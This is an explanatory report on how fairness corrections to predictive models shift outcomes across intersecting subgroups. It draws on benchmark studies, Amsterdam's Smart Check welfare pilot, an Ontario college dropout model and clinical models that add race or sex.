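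Some predictions change arbitrarily even when nobody retrains or corrects the model. Zhang and Chu ran a fixed language model on 204,204 records with a faster, less precise form of arithmetic. This changed 41 decisions on one graphics processor and 39 on another, with a 38% overlap between the two sets. Fairness corrections change far more decisions. It is less clear how such changes affect final decisions when a person reviews the score. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in college admissions, notes that evidence on this question was largely absent.

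### What a single attribute can hide

Both benchmark studies corrected for one attribute with two values, as did much of the later work. This is partly because the tools are limited. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a proposal for documenting corrections, notes that most older corrections can handle only attributes with two values, typically gender. The data are also old. Adult dates from 1994, the law school survey from 1991 and the Dutch census from 2001. The way a correction determines whose predictions change probably carries over to newer data, but the size of each subgroup's gain or loss may not.

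Neither study reports gains and losses separately for majority women and minority women. Krco and colleagues' age bands come closest, but they show the gap that remained in each band, not whose predictions changed. A rank correlation within a group doesn't show which members moved either. For women on Adult, the meta fair classifier's τ was 0.640. A mild shuffle of the whole list could produce that figure, but so could moving one-tenth of the women, all from the same minority, from the top of the list to the bottom with the order otherwise unchanged. That move would reverse 18% of pairs, giving τ = 1 − 2 × 0.18 = 0.64.

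## Experiments with several attributes and small subgroups

### What happens to the attribute left out

A correction for sex alone can leave the race gap unchanged, as in the first four-subgroup example, or widen it. Chen, Sarro and colleagues (2023) measured how often a gap widens in *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes*. They used five public datasets on income, reoffending, credit and healthcare, each with two sensitive attributes. They applied each of 11 corrections to one attribute at a time and measured the gap on the other. With four kinds of model and three measures of the gap, this gave 120 comparisons per correction, each averaged over 20 runs.

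The gap on the uncorrected attribute widened in 57.5% of comparisons, but it would widen in about half of them by chance if the corrections had no effect. The more informative figure is 29.1%, the share of comparisons in which the gap widened with what the paper calls a large effect, meaning that the change stood out clearly from the variation between runs, whatever its size in percentage points.

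The table shows seven of the 11 corrections. The last column comes from a second experiment, in which the researchers corrected for both attributes at once and checked whether the largest gap between any two subgroups narrowed.

| Correction | Other gap widened | Widened with a large effect | Subgroup gap narrowed when correcting for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds flips | 22.5% | 3.3% | 85.0% |
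| MAAT | 29.2% | 4.2% | 98.3% |
| Reweighing | 49.2% | 2.5% | 90.0% |
| Adversarial training | 64.2% | 40.0% | 36.7% |
| Meta fair classifier | 81.7% | 69.2% | 28.3% |
| Reject option | 85.0% | 68.3% | 6.7% |
| Fair-SMOTE | 88.3% | 63.3% | 56.7% |
| Average of all 11 | 57.5% | 29.1% | 63.6% |

MAAT combines a model trained for accuracy with models trained for fairness. Fair-SMOTE adds artificial records to balance the groups, which can unbalance the data on another attribute.

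Reject option widens the gap for the other attribute because of who is near the threshold. When it corrects for sex, it refuses men and approves women among the people whose predictions are uncertain. Chen and colleagues point out that these people tend to be minority men and majority women, who each have one advantaged and one disadvantaged attribute. Suppose each of the four subgroups has 1,000 people, and the correction refuses 100 minority men and 40 majority men while approving 100 majority women and 40 minority women. The majority gains 60 approvals and the minority loses 60. With 2,000 people in each race group, the race gap grows by six percentage points.

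Equalized odds flips may do better because they are random. In the first four-subgroup example, the lender approved 76% of majority men and 56% of minority men. If it refuses a random tenth of the approved men, the rates fall to 68.4% and 50.4%, and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 18. Approving a random tenth of the refused women also shrinks the race gap among women by a tenth. The lender narrows the race gap without using race, but only by ignoring people's scores.

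Chen and colleagues also report that the other gap widens less often when the two attributes are more positively correlated, meaning people advantaged on one tend to be advantaged on the other. This makes sense at the extreme, since two identical attributes would need only one correction. But the evidence is thin, because it comes from five datasets with correlations between −0.07 and 0.10, and two healthcare datasets with almost the same correlation differ by about 20 points in how often the gap widened.

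Correcting for both attributes lowered accuracy only slightly more than correcting for one, by 2.4% on average compared with 2.1%. The F1 score, which combines the share of positive cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right, fell by 1.7% instead of 0.8%. But even good corrections left most of the gap between subgroups. MAAT, the most consistent, reduced the gap in selection rates by 29% on average.

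### Two newer tests on health data

In *FairSelect*, Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian (2026) present software that tries 12 corrections, alone and in combination, on seven kinds of model. They tested it on records of 11,160 US patients with an irregular heartbeat, predicting who would have a stroke within two years. They measured gaps across the four combinations of race and sex, so the test shows whether corrections help these subgroups, but it does not isolate the effect on an attribute left uncorrected.

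A single correction narrowed the equalized odds gap in only 22.3% of runs, and the average gap grew by 0.072. Combinations of corrections narrowed it in 26.2% of runs, but the average gap grew by 0.163. The same software narrowed the gaps on average when applied to artificial data built to contain the bias that each correction targets. The stroke test was also difficult because the researchers trained the models in states with relatively few Black patients and tested them in states with more.

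A correction did much better in *Intersectional Fairness in Healthcare AI* (Kennedy, Farayola and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used 376,357 member records from an Irish healthcare organization to predict which members would be dissatisfied. They combined race, sex and age into ten subgroups and compared each subgroup's rate of favorable predictions with that of white men aged 65 and over, using a ratio in which 1 means equal rates.

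| Subgroup | No correction | Disparate impact remover | Exponentiated gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian men, 65+ | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Black women, 65+ | 0.78 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Black men, 65+ | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.07 |
| White women, under 65 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 1.15 |
| White men, under 65 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 1.17 |

The disparate impact remover raised the ratio for Asian men but lowered it for Black women. Of the nine subgroups compared with older white men, it moved seven further from parity. Exponentiated gradient brought every subgroup's ratio to between 0.99 and 1.17 and kept 93% of the original F1 score on average. It also moved younger white people from below older white men to above them.

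Each subgroup had at least 9,217 records, partly because the researchers merged rare combinations into a single category called "Other". The results therefore don't show what happened to the smallest subgroups.

### Levelling down

A smaller gap does not necessarily mean that anyone is better off. Suppose a lender has two models with these true positive rates:

| | Worst-off subgroup | Best-off subgroup |
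|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 60% |
| Model B | 65% | 95% |

Model A has the smaller gap, but it finds fewer good payers in both subgroups. A lender that replaced B with A to improve fairness would be levelling down.

The example is from *Fair Without Leveling Down* (Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues, 2023), which criticizes differential fairness, a common measure for subgroups. This measure is the logarithm of the ratio of the best-off subgroup's rate to the worst-off subgroup's. It is 0.18 for model A and 0.38 for model B, so A is rated as fairer. Overall accuracy may not reveal the harm either, because with many subgroups, most people are in neither the best-off nor the worst-off one.

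Their alternative also counts how badly the worst-off subgroup fares. If e_w and e_b are the error rates of the worst-off and best-off subgroups, then

unfairness = α × e_w + (1 − α) × e_b/e_w

where α, between 0 and 1, sets the weight on the worst-off subgroup.

The second term in this formula grows as the two error rates become more alike, so it mistakenly penalizes equality. The paper's discussion of models A and B is correct only if the term is 1 − e_b/e_w. Even then, model B scores better only when α is above 0.81, although the suggested default is 0.5. The published results fit the formula as printed, so the subgroups' error rates are a safer guide than the combined measure.

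Maheshwari and colleagues compared four corrections with an uncorrected model. One task was to detect smiles in photographs of faces, with 16 subgroups defined by sex, youth, attractiveness and pale skin. Another was to detect anxiety from written answers, with subgroups defined by gender, race, age and income. The table shows false positive rates, where lower is better.

| Method | Smiles, best-off | Smiles, worst-off | Anxiety, best-off | Anxiety, worst-off |
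|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 8% | 36% | 27% | 50% |
| Adversarial training | 7% | 32% | 28% | 53% |
| FairGrad | 14% | 39% | 33% | 59% |
| INLP | 9% | 34% | 27% | 49% |
| Fair MixUp | 8% | 37% | 30% | 61% |

FairGrad adjusts each group's weight during training. On the smile task it clearly levelled down, since differential fairness improved from 0.36 to 0.34 while mistakes increased in both the best-off and the worst-off subgroup.

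The other cases are less clear. Maheshwari and colleagues count a correction as levelling down if it does worse than the uncorrected model in either subgroup. INLP, which removes information about the sensitive attributes from the data, therefore counts on the smile task even though it helped the worst-off subgroup by two points. On the anxiety task, three corrections harmed both subgroups and widened the gap, which levelling down is supposed to narrow. Many of the differences are also within the variation between runs.

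The benefit for the worst-off subgroup shrank as the number of attributes grew. With one attribute on the smile task, the best correction improved the worst-off group's rate by 0.26 over the uncorrected model. With four attributes, only adversarial training improved the rate, by 0.03.

The worst-off subgroup's results also got worse under every method, which Maheshwari and colleagues attribute to fewer training examples per subgroup. Part of the decline is arithmetic, because a group's error rate is an average of its subgroups' rates. For any given model, the worst subgroup's error rate is therefore at least as high as the worst group's.

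### Can a correction avoid it?

One remedy is to give small subgroups more training data. *Synthetic Data Generation for Intersectional Fairness by Leveraging Hierarchical Group Structure* (Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to create artificial examples for a subgroup from the larger groups that contain it. One of the paper's datasets, of posts labeled for hate speech, has 14,171 examples from men but only 3,277 from African American men under 45. To add to that subgroup, the method blends examples from African American men, men under 45, and African Americans under 45. It chooses the blend so that the artificial examples resemble the real ones, then trains a model on equal numbers of examples from each subgroup.

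The researchers report that, in tests on four text and image datasets, the method improved fairness with a small loss of accuracy and without harming the subgroups. Maheshwari's doctoral thesis, *Measuring and Mitigating Allocation Unfairness Across the Machine Learning Pipeline* (2024), likewise reports better results in worst-case scenarios. The method is probably weaker where attributes interact, because it uses the same blending weights for every subgroup and so may miss what makes a subgroup different from the groups it belongs to.

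*Bias Mitigation Framework for Intersectional Subgroups in Neural Networks* (Kokhlikyan, Alsallakh and colleagues, 2022) presents a method meant to stop a model from associating race and sex with the outcome. The method adds training examples that contain only a person's race, sex or both, with every other feature blank and the outcome chosen at random. From these, the model should learn that race and sex alone do not predict the outcome. The table shows true positive rates for predicting who passes the bar exam from law school records.

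| Method | White men | Black women | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 96% | 77% | 87% |
| Race and sex removed | 96% | 83% | 86% |
| Small subgroups repeated in training data | 88% | 82% | 86% |
| Random-outcome examples | 94% | 90% | 86% |

The last two methods left similar gaps of six and four points, but they narrowed the gap in different ways. Repeating small subgroups did so mostly by missing more white men who would pass, while the random-outcome examples did so mostly by recognizing more Black women who would pass. A model can raise its true positive rate just by predicting "pass" more often, so a full comparison would also need each subgroup's false positive rate.

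The tabular experiments in *Software Fairness Dilemma* are also somewhat reassuring, because the disadvantaged group usually gained selections and the other group lost them, which is a transfer rather than levelling down. However, the disadvantaged group's false positive rate rose in 61% of cases, so some of the extra selections were mistakes.

To avoid the transfer, the researchers applied one correction only to the disadvantaged group. Overall accuracy hardly changed, and the overall selection rate was one percentage point higher than when they corrected both groups. A lender could accept the higher rate, but a college with a fixed number of places could not. The approach also protects only the advantaged group as a whole. A correction applied to all women can still help majority women and harm minority women.

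### Estimation error

All of these methods rely on estimated rates, and estimates for small subgroups are unreliable. If a subgroup's true selection rate is p, an estimate from n randomly chosen people has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

and about 95% of estimates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate. For a true rate of 50%:

| People in the sample | Standard error | Range of 95% of estimates |
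|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1 points | 36% to 64% |
| 5,000 | 0.7 points | 49% to 51% |

A hundred times as many people makes the estimate only ten times as precise.

An error of this size can change the direction of a correction. In the first four-subgroup example, moving the threshold by 0.01 changed 2% of a subgroup's decisions. A lender that set a threshold from a sample of 50 could easily misjudge the selection rate by 14 points and put the threshold 0.07 too high or too low, which is more than the entire race correction of 0.05 in that example.

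Comparing the highest and lowest subgroups magnifies the effect of sampling error. Suppose 16 subgroups all have a true selection rate of 50%, and an auditor samples 50 people from each. The highest and lowest estimates will differ by about 25 percentage points on average. With 5,000 people from each, the difference would be about 2.5 points.

Checking equalized odds takes even more data, because a true positive rate uses only the people who had the outcome. The stroke test set in FairSelect had 2,383 patients, 679 of them Black. About half the patients were women and 15% had a stroke, so the set probably included about 50 Black women who had a stroke. The estimated true positive rate for these women could therefore be off by 14 percentage points.

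Souligne and colleagues also report an equalized odds gap of exactly 1.000 for one uncorrected model, which would mean a rate of 100% in one subgroup and 0% in another. A gap that large is hard to believe when the smallest subgroup has 50 strokes, so some rates may come from far fewer people.

Small subgroups also cause problems during training. In *MIFair*, Monnier, George and colleagues (2026) add a penalty based on mutual information, which is zero when a person's subgroup gives no information about the model's prediction. They tested it on eight subgroups in the Adult dataset, defined by sex, race (white or non-white) and whether the person lives in a family.

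With a strong enough penalty, the selection rates of any two subgroups differed by at most 20 percentage points. True positive rates also came within 20 points, but the results were weaker, particularly for the non-white subgroups. Monnier and colleagues attribute this to the small number of high earners in the dataset. Their 20-point limit is generous, since the uncorrected race gap in the first four-subgroup example would have met it.

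The method makes its estimates from small batches of records during training. If a subgroup is 1% of the data and a tenth of its members have high incomes, about six in ten batches of 500 records will contain none of its high earners, so the penalty will have no data on them in those batches. Larger batches help, but not if the dataset itself lacks such people.

### Matching predictions to each subgroup's outcomes

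Multiaccuracy aims to make each subgroup's average prediction match its average outcome, rather than to make subgroups' predictions equal to one another. If a model predicts that 40% of minority women will repay and 50% do, the correction raises their scores by 0.10 on average. If the model predicts 45% for majority women and 40% repay, the correction lowers their scores by 0.05 on average. Shifts in opposite directions are therefore intended, and differences in selection rates can remain or grow.

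Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, define the condition for a collection of tests c. For every c in the collection,

average of c(x) × (f(x) − y(x)) ≤ α

Here f(x) is the prediction for a person with features x, y(x) is the outcome, and α is now the permitted error. If c is 1 for members of a subgroup and 0 for everyone else, the left side is the subgroup's share of the population times its average overprediction. A second test with the sign reversed limits underprediction. Like the size-weighted test for fairness gerrymandering, these tests give small subgroups weak protection.

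Multicalibration is stricter because it requires predictions to match outcomes among subgroup members with similar scores. Suppose half of a subgroup scores 0.8 and half scores 0.2, but 60% of the first half and 40% of the second repay. The average prediction and average outcome are both 0.5, so the model is accurate for the subgroup on average, but it is not calibrated because it overrates the first half and underrates the second.

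Kim and colleagues train a simple second model, the auditor, to achieve multiaccuracy by predicting the original model's errors on a small set of records with known outcomes. If the auditor detects a pattern in the errors, the algorithm adjusts the predictions to reduce it, then repeats the process until the remaining pattern is small enough. The auditor can work without data on race or sex if other features show where the errors are concentrated.

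The experiments tested the method on the Adult income data and on two sets of photographs, where the task was to identify a person's gender. The first set of photographs was balanced by sex and skin color, while 79% of the people in the second were men. The table shows error rates before and after the correction.

| Subgroup | Balanced photographs | Mostly male photographs | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
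| Black or dark-skinned women | 39.8% → 12.5% | 20.4% → 8.2% | 4.8% → 4.5% |
| Black or dark-skinned men | 1.0% → 2.9% | 2.1% → 4.3% | 15.8% → 13.9% |
| Other women | 5.2% → 1.0% | 23.4% → 11.7% | 9.8% → 7.3% |
| Other men | 0.0% → 0.8% | 0.6% → 3.2% | 24.9% → 18.3% |

In the balanced set, the number of misidentified dark-skinned women fell from about 35 to 11. The number of misidentified dark-skinned men rose from one to three, too few to conclude much from.

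The second set was much larger, with 6,880 test photographs, and there the algorithm did make more mistakes about men. The error rate for men who were not Black rose from 0.6% to 3.2%, which is roughly 140 more mistakes, while the algorithm made about 170 fewer mistakes about women. Kim and colleagues report that overall error fell from 5.4% to 4.1%, but their subgroup figures imply 4.9%.

This increase does not contradict their "do-no-harm" theorem, which is weaker than its name. For any subgroup that the auditor checks, the theorem guarantees only that

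new error ≤ 3 × old error + 4β

where β is at least α divided by the subgroup's share of the population. With α = 0.001 and a subgroup of 5%, β is at least 0.02, so an error rate of 1% could rise to 11%. Kim and colleagues call the bound very pessimistic and expect no increase in practice. The photographs show that increases do occur.

Every subgroup improved on the income data, and white men improved most because their error rate was highest. Part of this improvement probably came from starting with a weak model. Its error rate was 19.3%, compared with 15.4% for Monnier and colleagues' uncorrected model on the same dataset.

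### When the recorded outcomes are biased

Multiaccuracy and multicalibration treat the recorded outcome as the truth. That is reasonable when the record shows whether a borrower repaid a loan, but less so when it is someone's judgment. Suppose half of the minority women at a company perform well, but their supervisors give good ratings to only 40%. A model that predicts good performance for 46% of them already underestimates the group. Enforcing multiaccuracy would lower the prediction to 40%, and this would count as an improvement because the error is measured against the ratings.

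More data would not help, because it would only make the estimate of the wrong rate more precise. Monnier and colleagues defend their penalty by arguing that a model trained only for accuracy reproduces the bias in its data, so some loss of accuracy on biased records is acceptable or even desirable. But a correction that simply makes worse predictions can also lower accuracy on those records, and no one can tell from the records which has happened.

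## Evidence from welfare, college and hospital records

Amsterdam trained a welfare model on past investigations, in which the recorded outcome was an official's judgment. The city then corrected the model for nationality and used it on real applicants, so its records show what a correction did outside a benchmark.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and sends suspicious ones to an investigator, who can request bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model meant to take over the caseworker's first check. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more faulty applications.

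Smart Check calculated a risk score from 15 features, including earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and also postal codes, which can reveal ethnic background. An application with a score above 0.56 went to an investigator, so being selected was a harm to the applicant. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, one employee then checked whether the application needed investigating, a second investigated it, and a third made the decision.

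The training data came from 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* notes that more than half of these records had the label "investigation-worthy", although caseworkers flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. The city admitted that the labels were partly subjective.

To measure fairness, the city chose the false positive share, which is the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by everyone in the group. Equal shares would spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The false positive rate has the same numerator but divides by only those group members whose applications needed no investigation. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the first version of the model:

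| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared about 30% worse than Dutch applicants by the city's measure, but 70% worse by the false positive rate. The figures imply that 53% of Dutch applications and 40% of non-Dutch ones needed no investigation. If the city had lowered the share of all non-Dutch applicants who were wrongly flagged to the Dutch level of 13.7%, a non-Dutch applicant whose application needed no investigation would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch applicant.

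The first model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, a wider gap than between non-Dutch and Dutch nationals. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Caseworkers, by contrast, had wrongly flagged women more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than non-Dutch nationals.

### What reweighting changed

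The city corrected the model by reweighting its training data. Among applications worth investigating, it gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less, and among the other applications it did the reverse. As with the bank's mortgage applicants, these weights weaken the association between group and outcome, so a model trained on the weighted data is less likely to give higher scores to people who resemble non-Western applicants.

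Nationality was not an input to Smart Check, so the correction was attribute-blind and could affect scores only through the 15 features. If having several past addresses is more common among non-Western applicants, for example, reweighting would change the scores of everyone with several addresses. The model would also rely more on other features, some of which may be more common among other groups.

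The correction achieved its main aim, as Western and non-Western applicants ended up with almost the same false positive share. But the original model also had a higher false positive rate for full-time parents than for people without children, and Lighthouse Reports found that reweighting widened this gap. The city had not tested for this. It said in its Algorithm Register entry that the model treated groups more equally than caseworkers did on "almost all sensitive characteristics", giving age, country of birth and nationality as examples.

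The evidence about parents is fairly strong because it compares the model before and after reweighting, so a change in who applied cannot explain the wider gap. The comparison is imperfect because the city could not reproduce its original split between training and test data, and its figures for the reweighted model differ slightly from those in its own bias report. The wider gap also does not necessarily mean that the model wrongly flagged more parents than before, since it may have wrongly flagged fewer people without children. The features that caused the change are unknown.

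### Why the pilot is harder to interpret

In 2023 the city piloted the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 new applications. (The pilot ran from April to July according to the Algorithm Register, and from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports.) The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly better at finding faulty applications. It was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. In the first test, both gaps were in the opposite direction.

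The reweighted model had been close to balanced by nationality on the earlier data, and the pilot brought in a new set of applicants. At least part of the reversal must therefore come from something that changed between the two tests, rather than from reweighting overshooting.

The threshold of 0.56 was probably too low for ordinary applicants, because faulty applications were so common in the training data. Lighthouse Reports considers this a likely reason for the excess flags and says a higher threshold would have fixed the problem, but it finds the reversed bias harder to explain.

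A poor threshold can still determine which group fares worse. Suppose that, among applicants whose applications are sound, men's scores are spread evenly from 0.20 to 0.80 and women's from 0.40 to 0.64. A threshold of 0.60 wrongly flags 33% of these men and 17% of these women. Lowering the threshold to 0.45 raises those shares to 58% and 79%, so women now fare worse. The same reversal happens if the threshold stays at 0.60 and everyone's scores rise by 0.15.

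A drop in faulty applications would not by itself explain the reversal by nationality. In the earlier figures, a larger share of non-Dutch applications were investigation-worthy, so equal false positive shares required a false positive rate about 1.3 times as high for non-Dutch applicants. If the two groups in the pilot had equal proportions of sound applications and the rates stayed the same, the model would have wrongly flagged a larger share of non-Dutch applicants than of Dutch applicants, not a smaller one.

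Chance could also have contributed. Suppose half the applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of men and 12.2% of women. The difference would be about 1.4 times its standard error, which is within ordinary sampling variation. With rates of 25% and 30.5%, the difference would be about 2.5 times its standard error, and chance would be a much less likely explanation.

The pilot therefore shows that the model did not stay balanced in use, but it cannot show that reweighting harmed women. In early November 2023, an academic adviser recommended that the city stop using the model. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the adviser argued that the model risked automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown it was needed. The alderman responsible ended the pilot later that month. Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, whose errors had fallen more heavily on women and Dutch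 nationals.

### What the Amsterdam tables leave out

Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the city ran the journalists' tests itself and returned totals for gender, three age cut-offs, Dutch citizenship, Western citizenship, and full-time and part-time parenthood. Each table covers only one attribute, so none gives results for a combination such as women without Dutch citizenship.

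Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned about this before the pilot. In a letter to officials, he argued that reweighting might reduce bias against people with a migration background overall and still leave the model unfair to women with a migration background. Pulitzer Center reports the warning, but the published totals cannot settle whether he was right. Both columns of this invented example fit the same single-attribute results:

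| Share wrongly flagged | Possibility 1 | Possibility 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch women | 13% | 8% |
| Non-Dutch women | 11% | 16% |
| Dutch men | 11% | 16% |
| Non-Dutch men | 9% | 4% |

If the four subgroups are equally large, the model wrongly flags 12% of women, 10% of men, 12% of Dutch applicants and 10% of non-Dutch applicants in both cases. It wrongly flags non-Dutch women slightly less often than Dutch women in the first case, and twice as often in the second.

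The city could have told these two possibilities apart, because with 400 people in each subgroup, the standard error of each rate would be under two percentage points.

### Six corrections at an Ontario college

Amsterdam built its own model and could retrain it, but many colleges buy a model from a vendor and can adjust only its scores. McConvey and colleagues simulated the colleges' situation with 168,550 first-semester student records from a public college in Ontario, 97,599 for domestic students and 70,951 for international students.

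The researchers trained their own model to predict who would complete a program within the permitted time, then treated it as a black box. They applied six corrections to its output and tested the results on 42,138 records. In a working system, an adviser would contact students whom the model predicts will not finish. The most harmful error is therefore predicting that a struggling student will finish, because nobody would offer that student help.

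The table shows the results of correcting for residency. The last two columns give the share of struggling students (those who did not finish) whom the model missed.

| Correction | Predictions changed | Domestic, missed | International, missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 43.8% | 56.3% |
| One new threshold for everyone (GetFair) | 942 | 49.9% | 56.4% |
| Separate rescoring by group (decoupled classifiers) | 0 | 43.8% | 56.3% |
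| Reject option | 1,141 | 38.4% | 58.2% |
| Flips by bias score (MBS) | 76 | 43.8% | 55.1% |
| Bias mitigation post-processing | 706 | 43.8% | 77.3% |
| Group thresholds with a 50% target (GBCP) | 15,485 | 16.4% | 8.7% |

Bias mitigation post-processing tries to find predictions that would differ if the person belonged to another group, then replaces some of them. All 706 of its changes were to international students, and each one turned a prediction of failure into a prediction of success. This took nearly half of the flagged international students off the advisers' list. Based on the published rates, about 580 of the 706 did not finish.

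The correction that caught the largest number of struggling students did so by flagging more than half of all students. It flagged half of the international students who would finish anyway, up from 2%. McConvey and colleagues consider this useless for deciding whom to help first, since each adviser at a college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students would have to contact about 100 flagged students within weeks.

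Correcting for gender was a clear case of levelling down. The uncorrected model correctly predicted success for 96.6% of the women who would finish and 93.1% of the men. The MBS correction nearly closed this small gap by predicting success for almost everyone. It missed 83.7% of struggling women, up from 56.1%, and 73.4% of struggling men, up from 40.6%.

### Why group size was a poor guide

The researchers' versions of bias mitigation post-processing and reject option both treated the smallest group as disadvantaged and predicted success for more of its members. International students were the smaller group, but the model already predicted success for 91.6% of them, compared with 75.6% of domestic students, so both corrections widened the gap.

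For age and gender, the smallest group also had the lowest rate of predicted success, so the same rule shifted predictions in the intended direction. A developer who tested the code only on those attributes would not have noticed the problem. Random variation in training did not cause the problem, since all 706 changes went to international students in each of 20 runs with different random seeds.

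Whether international students were "already advantaged", as McConvey and colleagues say, depends on which outcome counts as good. They were if the good outcome is a prediction of success, for example because a flag carries a stigma. If the good outcome is help from an adviser, struggling international students were already worse off, because the model missed more of them. In that case, the code selected the group that needed help and moved its predictions in the harmful direction.

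The researchers ran both corrections again, this time treating the group with the lowest rate of predicted success as disadvantaged. Bias mitigation post-processing changed nothing, because its other rules assumed a small group. Reject option now favored domestic students and narrowed the gap in predicted success from 16.1 points to 8.6. The share of struggling students missed fell from 56.3% to 46.2% among international students but rose from 43.8% to 49.9% among domestic students. Because there are about three times as many struggling domestic students, the correction missed roughly 280 fewer international students and 510 more domestic ones.

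All six corrections handle one attribute at a time, which limits how a college could apply them. The results could still be broken down by combined attributes, but McConvey and colleagues don't report this. They knew each student's recorded gender and age group, so they could have shown whether the 706 changes fell mostly on international men or international women. These subgroups were probably large, unlike the group with no recorded gender, which had only 42 students in the test data. The uncorrected model correctly identified 12 of the 18 students in that group who finished (95% interval: 43% to 88%).

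The study used past records, so it did not affect which students had an adviser. The researchers could not compare their model with the vendor's, so the exact percentages may not apply to the college's actual system. Regardless of those percentages, code that helps the smallest group will misdirect its correction wherever that group is not the one in need.

### When adding race or sex makes predictions worse

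Hospital researchers have come closer to measuring effects on subgroups, but they studied what happens when developers add race, sex or age to a model to improve its accuracy rather than its fairness. This change often uses the same arithmetic as a fairness correction, with one term per attribute.

Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms*, propose a minimum standard for such models, which they call fair use. For every subgroup,

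gain = error rate without the attributes − error rate with them

must not be negative. In addition, no subgroup should be able to get more accurate predictions by reporting another subgroup's attributes. A patient who tells a clinic her age and sex should not get a worse diagnosis for it.

A simple model can fail this test if attributes interact. In one of their examples, all 25 young men and all 25 older women have a disease, while none of the 24 young women or 27 older men do. A model that doesn't use age or sex predicts "healthy" for everyone and makes 50 mistakes. The best model with one term for age and one for sex predicts the disease for everyone except older men. It makes only 24 mistakes, but they are all on the young women, whom the first model classified correctly.

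The same thing happened on a smaller scale with a model that screens for sleep apnea, a disorder that interrupts breathing during sleep. The published version of the paper, *When Personalization Harms Performance* (Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun, 2023), reports these error rates on the training data:

| Subgroup | Patients | Without age and sex | With age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 48 | 38.1% | 26.8% |
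| Men under 30 | 49 | 23.9% | 26.7% |
| Women 30 to 60 | 304 | 30.3% | 29.1% |
| Men 30 to 60 | 447 | 15.4% | 15.2% |
| Women over 60 | 123 | 19.3% | 21.9% |
| Men over 60 | 181 | 11.0% | 8.2% |

Predictions became less accurate for older women and young men, even though there were about six fewer mistakes for women overall and about two fewer for people over 60 overall. An auditor who checked sex and age separately would have found that predictions became more accurate for every group.

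The numbers of patients are small, and the losses amount to about three extra mistakes for older women and one for young men. On the test data, adding age and sex raised the overall error rate by one percentage point, to 34.2%.

Suriyakumar and colleagues repeated the comparison on six clinical datasets. In four of them, at least one subgroup had a statistically significant loss of accuracy with a standard model that has one term for each attribute value. This may overstate how common such losses are, because the researchers used a 10% significance level and tested four to six subgroups per dataset. They describe an adjustment for repeated testing but may not have applied it. Without it, six independent tests would produce at least one false alarm 47% of the time.

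Giving each subgroup its own term, the obvious remedy for an interaction, did not always work. In one set of heart patients, the standard model harmed older men. Adding a term for each subgroup removed that harm but introduced a new one for older women.

### The kidney injury case

The most detailed example concerns 2,066 intensive care patients with acute kidney injury who were receiving continuous dialysis. The model predicted which of them would die in intensive care, as about half did. Adding race and sex changed the error rate as follows, in percentage points:

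| Subgroup | 2022 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Black men | +5.2 | +2.7 |
| Men of other races | +5.0 | +1.9 |
| White men | −1.3 | −8.1 |
| Black women | −6.8 | −3.5 |
| Women of other races | −1.3 | −6.6 |
| White women | −2.0 | −2.0 |

The two versions of the paper report different amounts of change in accuracy, and the text of the 2023 version still gives the 2022 range. In both versions, across the six subgroups, predictions became less accurate for Black men and for men of other races, and more accurate for everyone else.

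Predictions for Black women improved, but the model was still wrong about more than half of them (52% or 56%, depending on the version), no better than random guessing. A separate model trained only on Black women cut their error rate to between 22% and 26%, though this result probably depends on very few patients, since the whole test set had only about 413.

Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest using the model without race and sex for any subgroup that does worse when they are included. They also suggest no longer asking male patients for their race. They estimate that this would lower the error rate by about 1%, because the gains for Black men and men of other races would outweigh the loss for white men. The 2022 figures make this plausible, but the suggestion looks much weaker with the 2023 figures, under which white men would lose 8.1 points.

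This design can show which subgroups gain or lose accuracy when a developer adds attributes, but not whose scores rise or fall. A higher error rate for Black men, for example, could mean that the model predicted too many deaths or too few. Race and sex also entered the model together, so the comparison does not separate their effects.

### Taking race out of a kidney equation

Doctors use a blood test, age and sex to estimate how well a person's kidneys filter blood. Until 2021, the standard US equation also included race, and gave a Black patient a higher estimate than a non-Black patient with the same test result, age and sex. Switching to the new equation, which leaves race out, raised the share of Black adults in the United States with low estimated kidney function from 7.1% to 9.9% and lowered the share among other adults from 7.5% to 5.9%, according to *Updated US Prevalence Estimates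 for Chronic Kidney Disease Stage and Complications*.

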